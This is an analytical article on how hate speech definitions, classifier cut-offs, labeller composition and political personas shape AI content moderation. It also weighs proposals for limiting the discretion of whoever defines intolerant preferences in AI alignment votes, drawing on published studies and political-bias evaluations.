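*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and two chatbots. Almost all describe an attack on a person or group, but they differ in which groups they protect. YouTube's definition listed immigration status and veteran status, while Facebook's listed neither but included caste and serious disease. "All immigrants are parasites" clearly counted as hate speech under YouTube's definition, but under Facebook's it counted only if "immigrants" referred to people's national origin. Only one of the 20 definitions, from a 2021 research project, listed political opinion.

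Some definitions also list exceptions. Melis and colleagues tested one that excludes attacks on a person's "personality traits, ideas, or opinions". Anyone applying it to "Islam is a plague" has to decide whether the sentence attacks an idea or the people who believe it. People arguing about laws against religious hatred dispute the same question.

To measure how much the wording matters, Melis and colleagues gave different definitions to three small language models and asked them to classify 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. One dataset, HateCheck, is a collection of short sentences written to test particular kinds of hateful and harmless speech. The researchers scored the models on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the dataset's labels.

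The language model Mistral 7B scored 81.7 on HateCheck when its definition included a sentence saying that hate speech can be implicit. When the exception for traits, ideas and opinions replaced that sentence, the score fell to 73.9. Of the other two models, Flan-T5 did better with any definition than with none, while Llama 3 did best without one, possibly because its training data included HateCheck.

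The two sentences also led Mistral to make different mistakes:

| Definition given to Mistral | Harmless sentences that resemble hate, wrongly flagged | Implicitly hateful sentences, missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| Includes the sentence on implicit hate | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| Includes the exception for traits, ideas and opinions | 23.3% | More than 27% |

The exception protects more harmless speech, and the sentence on implicit hate catches more attacks. HateCheck's scores can't show which definition is better, because they measure agreement with labels based on HateCheck's own definition.

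Leaving a group out of the definition can also change the results. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models from Chinese developers on 421 HateCheck sentences, changing only the group each sentence mentioned. The seven groups included women, Muslims and immigrants. All four models scored above 95% on HateCheck as a whole.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's written definition to the prompt. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, even though HateCheck's test sentences include immigrants as a protected group. With the definition in the prompt, a model called Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups".

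Naming a group in the definition had less effect. Without the definition, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Adding the definition, which lists sex, only reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

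One of Wang and Song's examples is close to the dispute over immigration limits. HateCheck labels "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" hateful, but even without the definition, Hy4 classed it as commentary on immigration policy. That description is inaccurate, because the sentence is about who may hold public office, not how many people may enter the country. But a sentence saying that more immigration would ruin the country would be much harder to classify, because many voters would see it as an ordinary argument for a limit.

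### Collecting the labels

Developers often train and test classifiers on examples labelled by people, and the labels depend partly on who assigns them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) cites 2022 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues on how labellers' beliefs and identities affect their decisions.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, asked 293 students and staff at a university whether each of 20 social media posts was hate speech. The posts came from a dataset in which ten were labelled hate speech and ten merely offensive. Participants also reported their Myers-Briggs personality type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality questionnaire. Participants of one type judged 67.5% of the posts to be hate speech on average, while those of three other types judged fewer than half to be.

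The survey averaged only about 18 people per type, so the exact ranking of the types means little. It also measured personality, not politics. Still, it suggests that people can disagree considerably with labels that a dataset presents as correct.

Political differences could matter in the same way. Solomon and colleagues found that Democrats are more willing than Republicans to remove most kinds of post. Wanting to remove a post is not the same as calling it hateful, but suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would call a certain post hateful. If three quarters of the labellers are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, 55% will call it hateful. If three quarters are Republicans, only 45% will. A majority vote would therefore label the post hateful with the first panel and not hateful with the second, and neither label would show how divided the panel was. A panel with equal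 numbers from each party would split evenly, so the developer would need a rule for ties.

### What a model learns from examples

A classifier can learn to associate hatred with a group's name instead of with attacks on the group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "gay". It suggests this happened because most training examples containing the word were labelled hateful. The same services often missed implicit hate speech.

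*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Perspective service flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and 508 harmless ones, so about six out of seven flagged texts were harmless. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome". A preference filter built on such a classifier could discard gay people's own statements about how an AI should treat them.

Classifiers can also mistake condemnation of hate speech for hate speech. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, Llama 3 wrongly flagged about 94% of the HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a newer model that Wang and Song tested in 2026, misclassified 27 of 173 such sentences, or about 16%.

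### Giving the model a political persona

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to classify texts without training it for the task. The prompt may include a *persona*, a description of someone whose point of view the model should adopt. Researchers use political personas to test how much a model's apparent politics affects what it flags.

Civelli and colleagues had six models answer a 62-question political test as each of 200,000 personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas that produced extreme answers and used them in classification tasks. On 10,000 texts, many of them about racial, religious and other social groups, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. But it labelled more of the texts hateful with libertarian-left personas (36.7%) than with authoritarian-right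 ones (31.5%).

The researchers then tested three of the models on 688 Reddit statements attacking political groups. The dataset labels all of these statements hateful, so a perfect score would be 100% in every cell:

| Model | Attacks on left-wingers flagged, left persona | Attacks on left-wingers flagged, right persona | Attacks on right-wingers flagged, left persona | Attacks on right-wingers flagged, right persona |
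|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smallest model flagged more attacks on both the left and the right when given a left-wing persona. The two larger models caught more attacks on either side when given a persona from that side than when given one from the opposite side. The same pattern held for attacks on liberals, communists, Democrats, Republicans and conservatives. Civelli and colleagues think this effect grows with model size, which is plausible, but three models from two families are too few to establish it.

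*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. The researchers tested eight models on 13,320 texts about ten groups, such as women, Muslims and Christians, using 300 versions of the prompt for each model and political persona. Each model estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text was hateful. Political personas and their wording accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in a model's average estimate.

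Those personas changed a model's answers to a political questionnaire much more than they changed what it called hateful. On an economic scale from -10 (left) to 10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored -2.7 without a persona, -7.4 as a Marxist and 6.9 as a supporter of free markets.

The two studies' results are compatible. Both used texts about social groups from the same dataset, and personas made only a modest difference on those texts. Civelli and colleagues found the strongest partisan effects on attacks against political groups, which Debevc and colleagues didn't test. A persona might therefore matter more when a classifier judges statements about politics.

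Yuan and colleagues found a much larger effect with personality types. When they gave one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, two personality descriptions that differed in a single trait, its classifications differed on 63% of posts. All the posts were hateful or offensive, so many were probably borderline. Debevc and colleagues point out that Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the test with varied prompts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the personality from that of the wording.

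The models' personas did not reproduce people's answers either. People with "feeling" personality types tended to call more posts hateful in the survey, while the "thinking" and "judging" traits made the models more confident that a post was hateful. A developer who replaced a varied panel of people with one model playing many roles could therefore get disagreements that do not match the panel's.

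The experiments show how much a prompt can change a classifier's decisions, and that a test of overall accuracy may not reveal the change. They don't show that deployed classifiers are partisan, and a company running a moderation service has no obvious reason to instruct its model to respond as a Marxist.

### Seven systems and the same insults

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems from OpenAI, Mistral, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek without assigning them personas. Some were built for moderation and others were general-purpose. Fasching and Lelkes generated 958,500 hostile sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with the same insults and calls to action, and each system scored the sentences from 0 to 1.

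The systems' average scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943:

| System | Average score for hostile sentences about "woke people" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.508 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 |

OpenAI's moderation service gave insults about Christians an average score of 0.814, nearly twice its score for the same insults about "woke people". Mistral's moderation service scored the two groups almost alike, at 0.970 and 0.943. The two services seem to differ in whether they protect people as much for their politics as for their religion. Across all seven systems, insults averaged 0.822 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.737 for religious groups, 0.686 for groups defined by migration and 0.557 for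 ideological groups.

A low score for "woke people" alone does not show partisan bias, because the classifier may give political groups on both sides less protection. Testing for bias requires replacing "woke people" with a similar group on the right and comparing the scores.

The systems also scored praise differently. Mistral's moderation service gave positive sentences about white nationalists an average score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02. Mistral's service seems to react to the group itself, as a filter on persons or doctrines would, whereas OpenAI's seems to react to the claim made about the group. "White nationalists are great people" praises people who would deny others equal citizenship, without directly attacking anyone. Whether it is hateful depends on whether hate speech includes support for hateful groups.

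Newer models have since replaced several of these systems. Artificial sentences also lack the context that people use to interpret real posts. The comparison shows that the systems disagree but not which is right. Both researchers are now comparing the systems' results with people's judgments and American legal definitions of unprotected speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work.

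### Choosing the cut-off

Whether a system flags a text depends on both the text's score and the system's cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the systems' decisions that OpenAI's moderation service flags texts scoring above about 0.40 and that Mistral's flags those above 0.629. OpenAI's average of 0.417 for insults about "woke people" is the lowest of the seven averages but still slightly above OpenAI's cut-off. Because cut-offs differ, comparing scores alone can exaggerate how much two systems disagree about what to flag.

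To show the effect of the cut-off, the table below keeps the scores the same and applies the two cut-offs that Fasching and Lelkes inferred. It gives each of the four contested wishes in plain words and then in hostile ones. The scores are invented because none of these studies asked classifiers to judge these wishes.

| Statement | Score | Cut-off 0.40 | Cut-off 0.629 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Members of our faith should be bound by its marriage rules." | 0.05 | Kept | Kept |
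| "Members who marry outsiders are filth and should be bound by our rules." | 0.66 | Flagged | Flagged |
| "The law should punish speech that stirs up hatred against racial or religious groups." | 0.18 | Kept | Kept |
| "Bigots are scum, and the law should punish what they say." | 0.44 | Flagged | Kept |
| "The government should admit far fewer immigrants." | 0.31 | Kept | Kept |
| "Immigrants are ruining this country, and the government should admit far fewer." | 0.58 | Flagged | Kept |
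| "Parliament should be able to override the constitutional court." | 0.02 | Kept | Kept |
| "These judges are parasites, and parliament should be able to override them." | 0.37 | Kept | Kept |

The lower cut-off flags three statements, and the higher one flags only the insult to people who marry outsiders. Neither flags the insult to judges, which gets a low score because most definitions of hate speech don't include judges as a protected group.

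Suppose that 60 of 100 participants want far fewer immigrants, 25 of those 60 use the hostile wording, and the other 40 participants politely disagree. With a cut-off of 0.629, the filter keeps everyone, and a limit on immigration wins 60 to 40. With a cut-off of 0.40, the filter removes the 25 who used the hostile wording, and the limit loses 35 to 40.

The 25 are not necessarily the people with intolerant motives. A man who wants fewer immigrants because he dislikes their race can write the plain sentence and still be counted, while a tenant who is angry about her rent may write the hostile one and be excluded. Participants who learned how the filter worked could keep their wishes and change only their wording.

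No cut-off would solve this problem. "The majority should be able to disenfranchise a minority" is one of the clearest examples of an illiberal preference, but it contains no insult. If a classifier scored it 0.12, any cut-off low enough to flag it would also flag the plain request for fewer immigrants, which scored 0.31, and the plain request for a hate-speech law, which scored 0.18.

Even for actual hate speech, developers have to decide which mistakes are worse. Debevc and colleagues tested models on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, using a cut-off of 0.5. For texts about Jews, their results imply roughly the following outcomes for every 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts:

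| Model | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 850 | 540 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 520 | 220 |

Gemma would catch 330 more hateful texts but wrongly flag about 320 more harmless ones. Someone who shares Waldron's concern for the targets of hate speech might accept that, while someone who shares Dworkin's concern for speakers might not. Harmless texts greatly outnumber hateful ones on most platforms, so Gemma would wrongly flag many more texts in practice. At the same error rates, it would catch 850 of 1,000 hateful texts but also flag about 53,000 of 99,000 harmless ones.

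## Ways to limit the discretion of whoever draws the line

Whoever chooses a filter's definition and cut-off can decide a close vote. Five proposals would limit that power: excluding only dangerous preferences, restricting results instead of preferences, testing the filter for bias, choosing the definition through a fair procedure, and trying several definitions at once.

### Excluding only what is dangerous

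The philosopher Kristian Ekeli describes a rule that lets a liberal state suppress illiberal ideas only when they are a "clear and imminent danger" to its security or stability. Pennanen writes in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that scholars often attribute a similar position to Rawls, who would restrict an intolerant sect only when it endangered other people's security or free institutions.

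A preference filter with this threshold would allow most contested preferences. A law against hate speech or a lower limit on immigration rarely threatens a country's stability in the near future, so a developer couldn't exclude support for either merely by calling it illiberal. But the developer would have to predict danger, and people's predictions often depend on their politics. When Israel's justice minister announced his plan to weaken the courts, critics expected a government without effective oversight, while supporters expected a return to an earlier balance.

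Rare dangers are also hard to identify. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 political movements would attack free institutions if they could, and that a panel of experts recognises 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless movements. The panel would flag about 59 movements, of which about 50 would be harmless.

Waiting until a danger is imminent should reduce such mistakes, since checking whether a group is collecting weapons is easier than forecasting what it will do in ten years. Quong would allow the state to act earlier. He thinks politically active citizens who reject liberal principles threaten stability more than reclusive groups such as the Amish, so a filter based on his view would be more likely to exclude people who take part in politics. Pennanen reports Michele Bocchiola's objection that it may often be almost impossible to tell whether a threat is real.

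Ekeli's rule also fits speech better than votes. A speech can start a riot, but a single survey answer endangers nobody, so the danger depends on how many people give the same answer. If 30 of 1,000 participants want to ban a religion, they will lose and there is no reason to exclude them, but if 600 want the ban, they will win unless the filter removes them. Intolerant preferences would count only when they made no difference. A developer could get the same result more openly by counting everyone and refusing to carry out the ban.

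### Counting every preference and limiting the result

Under this proposal, the developer publishes a list of rights, counts all preferences, and rejects any result that violates a listed right. Goodin calls this kind of check an output filter. Constitutional courts limit elected majorities in much the same way.

In the town where 60 of 100 residents oppose a minority's building permit, a court would decide only whether refusing the permit violates the right to worship. Nobody would have to work out which of the 60 dislike the minority, and if the court overruled the residents, they would know why.

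If the line is based on a list of human rights, people can still dispute which rights belong on it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sees human rights as a promising basis for AI because people with very different beliefs support them, including those from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But he describes a trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have much less support.

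A similar trade-off affects the four contested wishes. A short list that most people would accept blocks none of them, while a longer list may block all four.

| Wish | Short list: no killing, torture or arbitrary imprisonment | Longer list: adds free expression, equality, family life and access to a court |
|---|---|---|
| Bind members to their faith's marriage rules | Allowed | Blocked if the state enforces the rules on unwilling members |
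| Punish speech that stirs up hatred | Allowed | Blocked by free expression, or supported by equality |
| Admit far fewer immigrants | Allowed | Blocked if the limit keeps spouses apart |
| Let parliament override the constitutional court | Allowed | Blocked if access to a court includes a binding judgment |

Each entry in the last column depends on how someone interprets the right. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found agreement on five principles, such as fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. He adds that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system. For example, a right to free expression bars the police from confiscating a man's leaflets, but it doesn't obviously require a chatbot to write them.

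A list of rights still limits discretion if the people who write it have to publish it before they see the votes. They can't then add a right just because they dislike a result, though they can stretch the meaning of one already listed.

### Exchanging the sides

A swap test, which exchanges the political sides in an example, could catch that kind of stretching. AI developers use a related method to check whether their chatbots treat political opponents alike.

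Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of health care. Another model compares the two answers. A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

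| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In its comparison, Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the results, and Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed.

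Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked some of Claude's grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but not that their judgments are fair, since both could share the same bias.

Scores have since risen. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The newer model was more even-handed when asked to write humorous political stories or to persuade the user of a position. With scores this high, the test can show little further improvement.

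OpenAI's evaluation, from October 2025, covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal ones through neutral ones to emotionally charged conservative ones. A model scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
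- refusing to answer without good reason

The worst of the older models averaged 0.138, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but that figure includes responses about recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses did, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about 0.2% of those showed signs of bias, which is still low.

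OpenAI found that charged liberal questions pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The difference could come from political bias in the models, but it could also come from the questions, which are not exact mirror images. On immigration, the liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer when "our country is being invaded." Somebody has to decide whether the two questions are equally provocative before blaming the models for the difference.

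A developer who applies a swap test to a preference filter faces the same difficulty. Exchanging *positions* is often a poor test. "Women should have the vote" and "Women should not have the vote" are opposites, but a filter that keeps only the first is working correctly. Few people would mark a chatbot down for arguing better against slavery than for it. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints are the exceptions.

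Swapping the *groups* named in a statement is a better test for bias. If a filter drops "Catholics should not be allowed to build churches here" but keeps the same sentence about Muslims and mosques, it is probably biased. Even then, someone may point to a difference between the groups that justifies different labels.

| Original wish | After the swap | A difference someone might cite |
|---|---|---|
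| A church should expel members who marry unbelievers. | An atheist commune should expel members who marry believers. | Most members of the church were born into it, while the commune's members joined as adults. |
| The law should punish speech that stirs up hatred against Muslims. | The law should punish speech that stirs up hatred against Christians. | One group is a small minority with more to fear from such speech. |
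| The government should admit fewer people from a poor country. | The government should admit fewer people from a rich country. | People from the poor country have fewer good options at home. |
| A left-wing government should be able to override the court. | A right-wing government should be able to override the court. | One of the governments has already prosecuted journalists. |

People can check some of these differences, such as whether a government has prosecuted journalists. But the swap test can't determine whether a difference matters. Its main use is to make anyone who wants different labels give a reason, which others can dispute.

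A filter can also pass every swap and still favour one side. One that excludes all wishes to restrict speech treats the left and right alike, but it settles the dispute between Waldron and Dworkin in Dworkin's favour. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans mass-produced campaign messages for or against any candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every side, but it could matter more to a little-known challenger than to an opponent who can afford a large staff.

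### When a government defines neutrality

Governments can also set the standard that developers must meet. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Fortune (2025) later reported that Anthropic was highlighting its political neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

The order requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It defines neutral models as nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can easily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and ask suppliers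 for documents explaining how their models work.

The order does badly on a swap test. If a later president replaced "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", many of the order's supporters would probably call the new version partisan. They could reply that DEI is only an example, and that the order responded to real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. That is a fair reason to require accuracy but a weaker reason to single out one side's ideas, because a rule against inaccurate pictures would cover the same failure without mentioning DEI.

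The order also lists systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI. A neutral model is supposed to be fair to both sides on whether American institutions are systemically racist, so an official who treats any mention of the idea as ideological has already taken a side.

Supporters can also argue that a government, like any customer, may choose what it buys, and that the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to others. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to change it for everyone. The order reduces officials' discretion somewhat by letting suppliers comply through disclosure, such as by publishing a model's system prompt, but an agency still has to decide whether a supplier has broken the contract.

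In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the proposal that AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI failed because too few participants agreed with it. Two years later, an elected president imposed a similar rule on federal suppliers. People who disagree about which decision was right may still agree on who should decide.

### Letting a fair procedure choose the definition

Gabriel, who wrote his article at the AI company DeepMind, argues that the central problem is to find principles that people widely regard as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true morality and program it into machines. In his view, even people who had discovered it couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so they would be imposing their values on others.

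One method he considers is to ask which principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choosing this way would probably count the wish to punish someone for leaving a religion as intolerant, since any of them might turn out to want to leave one. The veil helps less with hate speech, because a person who might be either the target of a hateful leaflet or a writer whom prosecutors wrongly accuse of hatred still has to decide which would be worse.

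Gabriel also considers voting and public discussion. A vote can give a well-reasoned definition legitimacy, because the people it affects have endorsed it. A developer would have less discretion if the public had chosen the definition, and critics would have a way to change it.

Someone must still decide who takes part. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a filter should use a broad or a narrow definition of intolerance. 400 vote for the broad one. Another 300 vote for the narrow one because they worry about censorship. The remaining 300 want to ban a minority religion, and they vote for the narrow definition because it would let their preferences count. The narrow definition wins by 600 to 400. If the organisers had excluded the 300 who want the ban, the broad definition would have won by 400 to 300. But to exclude them, the organisers would have needed a definition of intolerance before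 the vote.

Gabriel would include the reasoned opinions of "all who are willing to cooperate in this venture". This resembles Rawls's requirement that people be reasonable, so it raises the same question of who qualifies. Gabriel himself asks a version of this question, which is whether an AI that learns values from people's behaviour should ignore fundamentalists. He also acknowledges that voting on how to vote could lead to a regress, and that it is unclear whether individuals or states should be represented.

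The choice of participants matters most for immigration. A definition chosen only by a country's citizens is unlikely to give foreigners' freedom of movement much weight, while one chosen by a sample of the world's population might. Existing codes of AI ethics come from a narrow group. Gabriel reports that in a review of 84 documents, companies wrote the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

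Even a fair and inclusive procedure can reach a bad answer. Gabriel points out that past societies accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. Voters in 1954 might well have called it intolerant to let atheists teach in colleges, or at least seen nothing intolerant in stopping them. Any definition adopted by vote should therefore be open to revision.

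### Publishing where the answer changes

Developers could also use several defensible definitions of an intolerant or illiberal preference instead of choosing one. They would calculate each result under every definition and publish which results change.

A simple check can show that some results are safe. Suppose that *a* people vote for the winning side and *b* for the losing side, and that *d* of the winners have a preference that at least one of the definitions would exclude. In the worst case for the winners, a filter removes all *d* of them and none of the losers. The result therefore holds under every definition if

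*a* − *d* > *b*

Here are three invented votes by 1,000 people on rules for an AI assistant:

| Proposed rule | For | Against | Supporters whom some definition would exclude | Supporters left in the worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help users harass a religious minority | 800 | 200 | 150 | 650 | Safe |
| Refuse to write jokes about religion | 520 | 480 | 60 | 460 | May change |
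| Help users argue for lower immigration | 700 | 300 | 450 | 250 | May change |

People can accept the first result without agreeing on a definition. The other two need a full calculation under each definition, because it may be that no single definition excludes enough supporters to change the outcome. The third vote has a much larger majority than the second, but its outcome is still in doubt because some philosophers' definitions would exclude most people who want immigration limits.

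Anthropic's political evaluation shows why it helps to try more than one measure. Grok 4 scored 30 percentage points higher than Llama 4 for even-handedness, but it acknowledged opposing views only 3 points more often (34% against 31%). Someone who saw only the second measure would think the models were about equally balanced.

The choice of grader mattered too. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 rescored answers to 250 of the prompts, and the two graders differed most on Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can rerun the test with a different standard.

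Under this proposal, someone still has to decide which definitions are defensible. Including the view that nearly all immigration limits are illiberal puts many results in doubt, but excluding it hides a position that serious philosophers have defended. Classifying preferences under each definition also takes judgment, especially if a definition depends on motives that participants haven't revealed.

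The developer also has to decide what the assistant should do when the definitions give different results. The developer could let users choose, at least where the answer affects nobody else, or follow the unfiltered vote and publish the definitions that would have reversed it. If the developer also published the participants' anonymised answers, critics could test whether the result held under a definition that had been left out.
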